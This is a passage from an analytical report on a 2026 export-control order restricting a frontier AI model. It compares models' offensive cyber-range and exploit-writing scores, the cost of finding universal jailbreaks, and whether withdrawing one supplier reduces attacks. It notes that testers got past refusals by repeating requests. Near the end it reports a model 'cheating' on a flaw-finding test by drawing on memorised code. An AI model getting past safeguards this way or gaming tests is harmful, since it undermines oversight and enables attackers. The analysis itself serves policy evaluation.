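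Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that Amazon's technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. But its announcement reports no trial of the technique on harder software, where those abilities would show. Someone could have tried Amazon's prompt on code containing flaws that only top experts can find, and checked whether the classifiers blocked the answer. Officials would have learned much more about the wide reading from that test than from another demonstration that Haiku 4.5 can exploit an easy bug.

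### How models from different developers compare

AISI measures a model's attacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model tries to break into. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In each attempt, the model works without human help and can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

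Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, became the first to complete the range in April 2026. AISI also reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises testing individual hacking skills. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025.

In a later round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for these counts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is better evidence that Mythos Preview leads, because it solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had solved it before. It is unclear whether safeguards were on in these runs.

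AISI noted that a later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable. This complicates any finding of equivalence, because a rival can update its model to match the restricted one while keeping the same name.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) provides the broadest comparison. Kimi K3 is Moonshot AI's successor to the Kimi model in Anthropic's test. The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but they never stopped it from attempting an attack.

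On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Within about three months, completing the range was no longer rare.

The gap was wider in writing exploits. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities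 on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

These results fit Stamos's description fairly well. Many models can find ordinary bugs, but far fewer can turn a difficult one into a working attack. The results also suggest that in June the leading American models differed less from one another than from the Chinese models. But the written findings group the leading American models together and give no separate score for Mythos 5, so Anthropic is still the main source for its claim that Mythos 5 beat every other model.

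AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, and tested three OpenAI models on it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The model has to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

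AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got these results. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test: nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

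Zero Energy also shows how an easy test can hide a large difference between models. The leading models already average 28.5 out of 32 steps on the range, which leaves little room to separate them. Two models that look equal there may get very different results on a better-defended network. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the December results can't show whether OpenAI had overtaken Mythos 5.

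### How far open-weight models lag

No order can recall an open-weight model, so it matters how good these models are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

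AISI estimated the lag by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography, and gave each model five attempts at each task. The difficulty ranged from tasks a technically minded beginner could solve to tasks requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the cyber range.

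Safeguards did little to restrict the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

These results support Anthropic on the narrow reading. Opus 4.6 was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in the Amazon report, and GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short tasks. By the end of June, an attacker could probably have got the same output from a model running on their own hardware.

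They provide much less evidence about the wide reading. AISI warned that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In its July results, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range once but achieved no arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench.

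AISI considers its range comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it doesn't know how to attack. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined group might get somewhat better results from them.

### Why equal scores may not mean equal use to an attacker

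The tests above measured different things, partly because the testers treated safeguards differently.

| Test | Main result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's repeat of the Amazon tasks | All eight named models wrote the exploit demonstration | Other models needed no bypass to find the flaws, according to Anthropic |
| AISI's 32-step range, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 completed | Unclear |
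| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 and leading American models | Step 17 and step 28.5 on average | Off for American models; on for Kimi K3, with no effect |
| AISI's open-weight comparison | Lag of 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models' refusals were rare and easy to get round |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | Both Astra models solved it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did | Off |

Turning safeguards off makes sense when testers want to know what a model's weights can do. But attackers have to use the models that companies sell, and the safeguards on these vary widely. In July the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks, which combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, on each of four frontier models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as cybersecurity.

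FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a working one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The searches on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $14,200 and found none.

An attacker with a few hundred dollars would therefore get more help from Grok or Gemini than from Fable 5, even if Fable 5 is much better at hacking without its safeguards. But FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic added its new classifier, so the version that the government restricted in June may have been easier to misuse than the result suggests. The attacks were also fairly basic, and a well-funded intelligence service would try harder.

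For an attacker with one attempt, a model that completes an attack 60% of the time is twice as useful as one that completes it 30% of the time. With five independent attempts, the stronger model has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and the weaker model about 83%, so the weaker model is nearly as good. Even a model with a 10% success rate would succeed at least once about 41% of the time. In a real network, though, each failed attempt may alert the victim. AISI's 32-step range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes unreliable models look more useful than they would be in practice.

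Weaker models can be cheaper to use. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. For easy work like the Amazon tasks, an attacker has no reason to pay for the best model. For hard work, a low price doesn't help if the model never finishes. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 but reached only step 11 on average.

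Monitoring also pushes attackers away from hosted models. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks and shut down attacks. No provider monitors someone who runs GLM-5.2 on private hardware. A cautious criminal might accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy, and restricting Fable 5 would then do very little to stop that person.

AISI's ranges test models working alone. Help Net Security points out that on Zero Energy, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled hacker might do most of the work and need a model for only one difficult exploit. For that person, the difference between 20 and 0 successes on ExploitBench matters more than the average number of steps completed on a range.

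### Scoring the June bypass

After the order ended, Anthropic published a draft of the jailbreak scale it had promised as part of the settlement. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It keeps the four criteria announced with the settlement, under the names capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

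Output gets the highest score for capability gain if it matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misusing it would have severe consequences. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Discoverability scores range from zero for a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential to the full score for a public one.

Anthropic scores a jailbreak's capability gain first. If that score is zero, Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops scoring. Otherwise, the reviewer adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise the final level if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

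On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score CJS-0, and its breadth would not be scored. Eight other models could write the same exploit and at least three could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. If the other models had succeeded only rarely, the capability gain might be slightly above zero, which is one reason the missing success rates matter.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

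Anthropic applies the same logic to Fable 5's classifiers. It tries to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but classes other searches as low-risk and aims to allow many of them. Anthropic can therefore justify letting Fable 5 do more when a rival releases a better model.

The scale works well for the narrow reading of the order but badly for the wide one. Suppose researchers demonstrate a new technique on easy bugs, but it would also work on very hard ones. The demonstration gives an attacker nothing new, so a reviewer who scores only what the researchers submitted will score capability gain at zero and never look at breadth. Reviewers could avoid this by trying the technique on harder targets before they score capability gain. The draft lets them raise the final level at their discretion, but they would have to suspect a problem first.

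Another weakness is that one developer's poor safeguards can lower the score of a jailbreak of another developer's model. If anyone can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, whatever the jailbroken model can do arguably counts as an existing tool. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would then score only for what it adds beyond that tool. This baseline is reasonable for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, but it is wrong for a control meant to restrict a capability across all models.

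The closest thing to a finished version is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum scores each of almost the same four criteria from zero to three, groups them into severity and likelihood, and combines those two into a rating from low to critical.

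Capability gain remains the most important criterion, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing models and tools again scores zero. The June bypass would still score zero if Anthropic's test is right. But the Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 of the framework yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and has asked for comments by 21 December 2026.

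## How much access falls when one supplier is removed

Restricting one model prevents an attack only if the attacker gives up or does worse with another model. The effect therefore depends on how many attackers switch and how good the substitute is.

### A simple estimate

Suppose N people try a harmful task with the restricted model and a fraction p of them succeed, which makes Np successes. The government then withdraws the model. Some of these people give up, while a fraction d, the switching share, move to another supplier. If a fraction q of the switchers succeed with the best substitute, Ndq successes still happen. The withdrawal has prevented

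N(p − dq)

successes. Dividing this by Np gives 1 − dq/p, the fraction of the restricted model's harm that the withdrawal prevents.

The three cases below use invented numbers. In each case, 1,000 people make one attempt apiece, 400 of them with the restricted model, and 95% of those who lose their model switch to another.

In case 1, every model succeeds 30% of the time, so there are 300 successes before the withdrawal. Afterward, the 600 people on other models still produce 180 successes and the 380 switchers produce another 114, for a total of 294. The withdrawal prevents only the six successes that the 20 people who gave up would have had.

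In case 2, the restricted model still succeeds 30% of the time, but its rivals succeed only 10% of the time. Before the restriction, there are 180 successes, 120 of them from the restricted model. After it, users who switch to rivals get 38 successes, and the total falls from 180 to 98.

In case 3, all the models again start with a 30% success rate, but the government applies a general rule to every supplier it can reach. The only model left is an open-weight one that succeeds 10% of the time. All 1,000 people lose their model, 950 switch to the open-weight one, and 95 succeed.

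| Case (invented numbers) | Successes before | Successes after | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One model withdrawn, rivals equally good | 300 | 294 | 6 (2%) |
| 2. One model withdrawn, rivals much weaker | 180 | 98 | 82 (46%) |
| 3. General rule, weak open-weight model remains | 300 | 95 | 205 (68%) |

The share of users who switch matters a lot in case 1. If only half switched, the withdrawal would prevent 60 successes instead of six. In case 2, the same change would raise the number only from 82 to 100, because most switchers fail anyway. An official who is sure that the target is far ahead of its rivals can therefore act without knowing much about switching, but one who suspects that the rivals are about as good needs a reliable estimate of it. The restriction also prevents fewer successes in case 1.

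The result in case 3 depends heavily on the open-weight model's success rate. If that rate were 20% instead of 10%, the general rule would leave 190 successes. At 30% it would leave 285, and the rule would do little more than a company-specific control does in case 1.

The formula can also give a negative answer. Suppose good classifiers keep the restricted model's success rate at 5%, while a rival with weak safeguards allows 30%. Withdrawing the first model would then add 94 successes, because 380 people would switch to the rival, where they are more likely to succeed. A careless attacker might otherwise have stayed with a familiar subscription, although a skilled one would already have found the rival.

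Several simplifications make the estimate overstate the restriction's effect, including the assumption that each person tries only once. If everyone in case 2 could make five independent attempts, users of the weaker models would partly catch up, and the withdrawal would reduce the number of people who succeed at least once by 31% instead of 46%. With enough free attempts, the result would approach that of case 1.

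The formula also treats all successes as equally harmful. A restriction might prevent very few attacks overall but a large share of the worst ones, for example if the restricted model's extra successes are break-ins at hospitals and the rivals' successes are defaced websites. In that case, officials should run the calculation separately for each kind of attack.

### The cost to defenders

The same formula estimates how much defensive work a restriction prevents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people attempt 10,000 defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing a flaw, that they use the restricted model for 4,000 of those tasks, and that the success rates are the same as before.

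Defenders may well switch at a lower rate than attackers, because an employee often needs approval to send company code to a new supplier, while a criminal does not. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a mid-June post by a company that sells access to hundreds of models, recommended MiniMax M3 to customers who had lost Fable 5. It also warned that a Chinese laboratory hosts M3's API, which raises questions about data governance. If 70% of defenders switch, the losses are as follows.

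| Case (invented numbers) | Attacks prevented | Defensive successes lost | Lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One model withdrawn, rivals equally good | 6 | 360 | 60 |
| 2. One model withdrawn, rivals much weaker | 82 | 920 | about 11 |
| 3. General rule, weak open-weight model remains | 205 | 2,300 | about 11 |

Whether any of these trades is worth making depends on how much damage an attack does and how much a repair prevents. Case 1 is clearly the worst, because defenders lose 60 successful tasks for each attack prevented. Nearly all the attackers carry on as before, while 30% of the defenders stop. Defenders lose far more tasks in total under the general rule than under the restriction in case 2, but they lose the same number per attack prevented.

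A government can improve the trade-off by letting vetted defenders keep the model. Lutnick did this for some Mythos 5 customers on 26 June, two weeks into the order. Defenders probably lost less with Fable 5 than its popularity suggests, because its classifiers already blocked much security work. Neither column of the table includes ordinary programming, which made up far more of Fable 5's use than security work did.

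### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Nobody has measured d for attackers, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary people who lost access to an online service. In an early case involving AI, Italy's data protection authority announced on Friday 31 March 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the block began the next day.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines what happened to software developers. It uses public activity records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally, such as a slow Monday.

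The researchers mainly measured whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. On the first two business days after the ban, developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to publish one. Over the next three business days, the researchers found no significant difference.

Italians looked for ways around the block. Searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day of the block. Over the week they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymous network, rose by just under 10%. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that developers lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then returned to normal.

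The evidence for a 50% fall in releases is weaker than it first appears. Releases are rare, and the share of developers making one on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The researchers found no significant effect on three broader measures of activity, or on any measure for developers who listed no organisation. One significant result in eight comparisons could easily be chance, although releases were the researchers' preferred measure and, as expected, they found no effect on activities unrelated to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimated a smaller effect, an 8.7% fall in productivity. It notes that people who got round the block would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect of losing ChatGPT.

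The developers may also have recovered by switching tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky's data don't distinguish developers who returned to ChatGPT through a VPN from those who moved to Copilot or wrote code unaided, so the study gives no value for d.

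People could get around Italy's block on ChatGPT because the service was still running everywhere else. When Anthropic switched Fable 5 off worldwide in June 2026, a VPN was useless. The order as Lutnick wrote it was closer to the Italian case, because Americans would have kept access while foreigners lost it. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, foreign attackers could have tried borrowed American accounts, and many probably would have.

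The speed of the recovery is more useful for thinking about June. Suppose that in case 1 the attempts are spread evenly over an 18-day order and every switcher loses two days to finding and learning a new model. The switchers then make about 42 fewer attempts and succeed about 13 fewer times, which lowers total successes from about 294 to 281. During such a short order, the delay prevents more attacks than people giving up does. But some of those attackers will finish two days late, and over a year the same two days would hardly matter.

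### Blocking one piracy site or many

Britain's blocking of piracy sites allows a direct comparison between restricting one supplier and restricting many. In 2012, courts ordered the country's main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Each round of blocks restricted access to the sites but left the pirated files online.

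Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used records from a company that pays people to let it track their web browsing. Almost everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites, because someone who had visited a blocked site 50 times a month lost much more than someone who had visited once. If the heavier users changed their behaviour more, the blocks were probably the cause.

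| Blocks | Other piracy sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | More visits to other torrent sites | No lasting increase |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites; no evidence of a fall at torrent sites | Up about 8% among affected users |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fewer visits | Up 7% to 12% among affected users |

Visits to the blocked sites fell by 80% or more after each of the three blocks. But after the Pirate Bay block, the heaviest users moved to other torrent sites, which help people download files from each other. Their average monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Lighter users mostly visited those other sites less than before. A small number of heavy users also turned to VPNs.

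As in Italy, those figures show roughly what people did, but not exactly what share of them switched. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer monthly visits to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to other torrent sites, so the figures don't imply that nearly everyone switched. They don't imply that nine in ten gave up either, because a person can download several films in one visit, and someone who visits seven times a day is often browsing without downloading. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), an earlier report on the same blocks, describes the effect on total piracy as small.

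Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked better because it made it harder to find and learn to use another site. In 2013, visits fell at file-hosting sites, which people often reach through link sites, and some of the blocked sites were link sites. Torrent sites, which don't depend on those links, showed no clear decline. If the large wave of blocks had instead worked by frightening people with evidence that the authorities were serious, visits to all kinds of piracy site should have fallen.

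The benefit from the larger blocks was still modest. The 7% to 12% rise in 2014 is about one extra legal viewing session per affected person every four to six months. The researchers followed people for only three months after each wave of blocks, and pirates may have found new sites later. For 2012 and 2013 they had averages for ten groups of users instead of individual records, which makes those results less certain. A stricter statistical test of the 2013 rise in legal streaming gives a p-value of 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

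The research centre behind the study receives money from the Motion Picture Association of America, which wants governments to block piracy sites. Danaher told TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that he can publish his results whatever the studios think of them. The film industry probably did not want the finding that blocking one site brought no gain to legal services.

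Other research on piracy fits the formula fairly well. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found no lasting fall in piracy after internet providers in the Netherlands blocked The Pirate Bay. After the authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular German link site, new link sites took its place. But when the American government shut down Megaupload in 2012, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. Megaupload stored the files itself, so its closure also broke many links on other sites. Removing one supplier can work if it holds something the others lack, as in case 2.

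Two differences between piracy and AI suggest that blocking one AI supplier would have even less effect than blocking The Pirate Bay did. First, someone who loses a piracy site can get the same entertainment legally from Netflix for up to £10 a month. An attacker who loses a hacking tool has no legal way to get the same result, so has less reason to give up. Second, finding another AI model is much easier than finding a safe piracy site, because AI companies advertise their products and independent testers rank them publicly.

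Attackers have a harder time than film pirates in one respect, because a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on the next, and finding a new jailbreak takes skill or money. FAR.AI's tests suggest that finding one costs very little on some models.

### Usage data from June 2026

The most widely quoted figures about the order come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter usage fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The article was about how the government's restrictions had increased interest in open models, so readers could easily assume that the order caused the drop.

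The shift towards Chinese open-weight models started long before the order began on 12 June. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that these models' share of OpenRouter traffic was below 2% in late 2024 and later reached about 61% among the top models. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that they grew from a small fraction of usage to more than half in the months after March. Lower prices are an obvious explanation unrelated to export law.

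Weekly figures make the timing even clearer. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the 18 days, gives each company's share of the tokens in users' prompts, based on OpenRouter's data. The last row below is the combined share of the three American companies.

| Share of OpenRouter prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
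| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All three | 33.0% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 29.4% |

On these figures, the three companies' share was already 33% in the first week of June, before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the whole fall that Dawn reported could have happened without the order. Dawn doesn't explain how it calculated its percentages, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, but there is no good reason to attribute any of that fall to the order.

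The order might still explain why Anthropic's share fell later in June. The share dropped 3.1 percentage points from its peak in the week Fable 5 was released, and *Quantitative Analysis* argues that Z.AI took most of this with its new GLM-5.2. But programmers trying out Fable 5 inflated that peak, and measured from the week before the release, the drop was only 1.5 points. Anthropic's total traffic still rose by more than a fifth between the first and last weeks of June, because usage of OpenRouter as a whole grew by about a third.

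Changes of this size also happen without any government order. DeepSeek's share fell by 4.4 percentage points between the first and second weeks of June. MiniMax gained 3.6 points in the same period and then lost 4.0 the following week.

The daily figures for Z.AI's GLM models provide a better test of whether Fable 5's users rushed to Z.AI. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on a Friday night, but GLM traffic had not jumped by Monday. It was about 50 billion tokens that day, below the daily average of 63 billion for earlier in the month. It rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when Z.AI published the weights.

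Some former Fable 5 users may have been waiting for a good alternative and switched as soon as GLM-5.2 appeared. But a cheap new model would have attracted plenty of traffic anyway, and the data can't separate the two effects. *Quantitative Analysis* also overstates the jump by starting Z.AI's share at zero, when the post's own daily numbers show that the older GLM-5.1 was already handling nearly 2% of all traffic in early June.

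Even perfectly accurate token shares would not measure the switching share, which counts people, because models use different amounts of text for the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* puts GPT-5.5 at about 16,000 tokens where Claude Opus 4.8 uses about 41,000. If a programmer moved all their work from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5, their token use would fall by more than half. Prices differ even more. In April, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens among OpenRouter's leading companies but 46.3% of the spending.

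OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing little more than a setting. Kilo's customers are in a similar position. Within days of the shutdown, Kilo recommended GPT-5.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Chinese models as replacements, and it reported that MiniMax M3 had become the third most popular model among its users on OpenRouter. Kilo gave no earlier ranking, so M3 may have been just as popular before the shutdown.

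Price was no obstacle to switching. The Next Web lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. But not all users could move to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6. Dawn reports that, shortly after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for that model.

Anthropic was gaining business customers in the same months that American AI companies were losing token share on OpenRouter. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, tracks the share of its American customers that pay each AI supplier. Anthropic's share was 34.4% in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put it at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 points from June.

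But a business can keep paying Anthropic while its programmers do most of their work elsewhere. Many subscribers weren't paying extra for Fable 5, since Anthropic had included it in their plans until 22 June. They also kept access to Anthropic's older models, and Opus 4.8 was good enough for much of their work. Someone who fell back on Opus 4.8 changed models but not suppliers, so the change would not appear in market-share tables. An analyst estimating the effect of restricting a named model has to count these users as switchers too.

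Spending figures offer a hint that some customers switched suppliers temporarily. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on one company's card payments, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. Some customers may have moved their spending to OpenAI for a few weeks and then returned, but ordinary competition between two closely matched companies could also explain these figures.

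OpenRouter or Kilo could produce a much better estimate by tracking the accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June over the next 18 days. They could count how many switched to another company's models, how many used an older Claude model and how many stopped, then compare them with similar accounts that had never tried Fable 5. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

### Why attackers may behave differently

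Even that comparison would cover ordinary users, and their switching does not measure how readily attackers switch. An office worker who loses a favourite chatbot may wait a few weeks for it to return, but a criminal who expects to make money from a break-in, or an intelligence officer with an assignment, has a stronger reason to look elsewhere. Providers also ban abusive accounts, so regular offenders have had practice at switching.

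Other attackers may be less likely to switch to another model. An amateur who copied a working jailbreak from a forum may be stuck when the model it worked on is removed. A cautious attacker may not want to draw attention by testing harmful requests on an unfamiliar service. The value of d probably varies widely between these groups, and the 0.95 in the worked cases is only a guess about a determined group.

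The number of attackers, N, is just as uncertain. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so attackers had little time to build an attack around it. It was a poor choice for anyone without a good jailbreak, and an attacker who was already using another model lost nothing when it went offline. If N was small, the order prevented few attacks during those 18 days, no matter what the switching share was.

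Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers could learn something about attackers by comparing the accounts they caught misusing their models before and after 12 June. They would need to pool their records, because a company can't see where attackers go after they leave. The comparison would still miss anyone who moved to an open-weight model on private hardware, which is the destination that matters most for a capable group.

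Without such records, the success rates are a better basis for judging the order than guesses about switching. Other models could do the easy tasks in the Amazon report, so for those tasks the order resembled case 1 and could have stopped few attackers other than those who gave up. It could have resembled case 2 only for harder attacks that Mythos 5 could carry out and other models could not, and only if attackers had a way to access those abilities.

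## How long a developer's own restriction keeps a capability scarce

A company can hold back its own model without a government order. Anthropic did so in April 2026, two months before the export-control order, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders but not to the public. Like a company-specific control, this did not restrict rivals, so it could keep the capability scarce only until another developer released a similar model.

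### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The company expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

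The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, arguing that the software industry needed time to prepare. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had attacking ability comparable to that of Mythos, and Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that anybody could already use GPT-5.5. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

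| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 publicly available | By 30 April | 23 at most |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June | 63 |
| Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 |
| Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights | 27 July | 111 |
| Z.AI's planned date for GLM-5.3's weights | 28 August | 143 |

The scarcity ended on different dates for different attackers. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and ran on OpenAI's servers, so the 23 days apply to an attacker who could get past the safeguards and didn't mind OpenAI seeing the traffic. One who wanted privacy had to wait for an open-weight model.

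It is harder to say when that wait ended. SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall cyber ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had reported a substantial gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it still fell well short of the leading models at writing exploits.

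GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model with a good claim to be comparable to Mythos. Z.AI announced it on Friday 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic later put the model's hacking ability in the same class as Mythos's (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.AI and wants tighter rules on dangerous models, so its judgement needs independent support.

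Outside tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. The security company Irregular asked the model to carry out 13 simulated multistage attacks. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Remembered code helps it much less with private software it has never seen.

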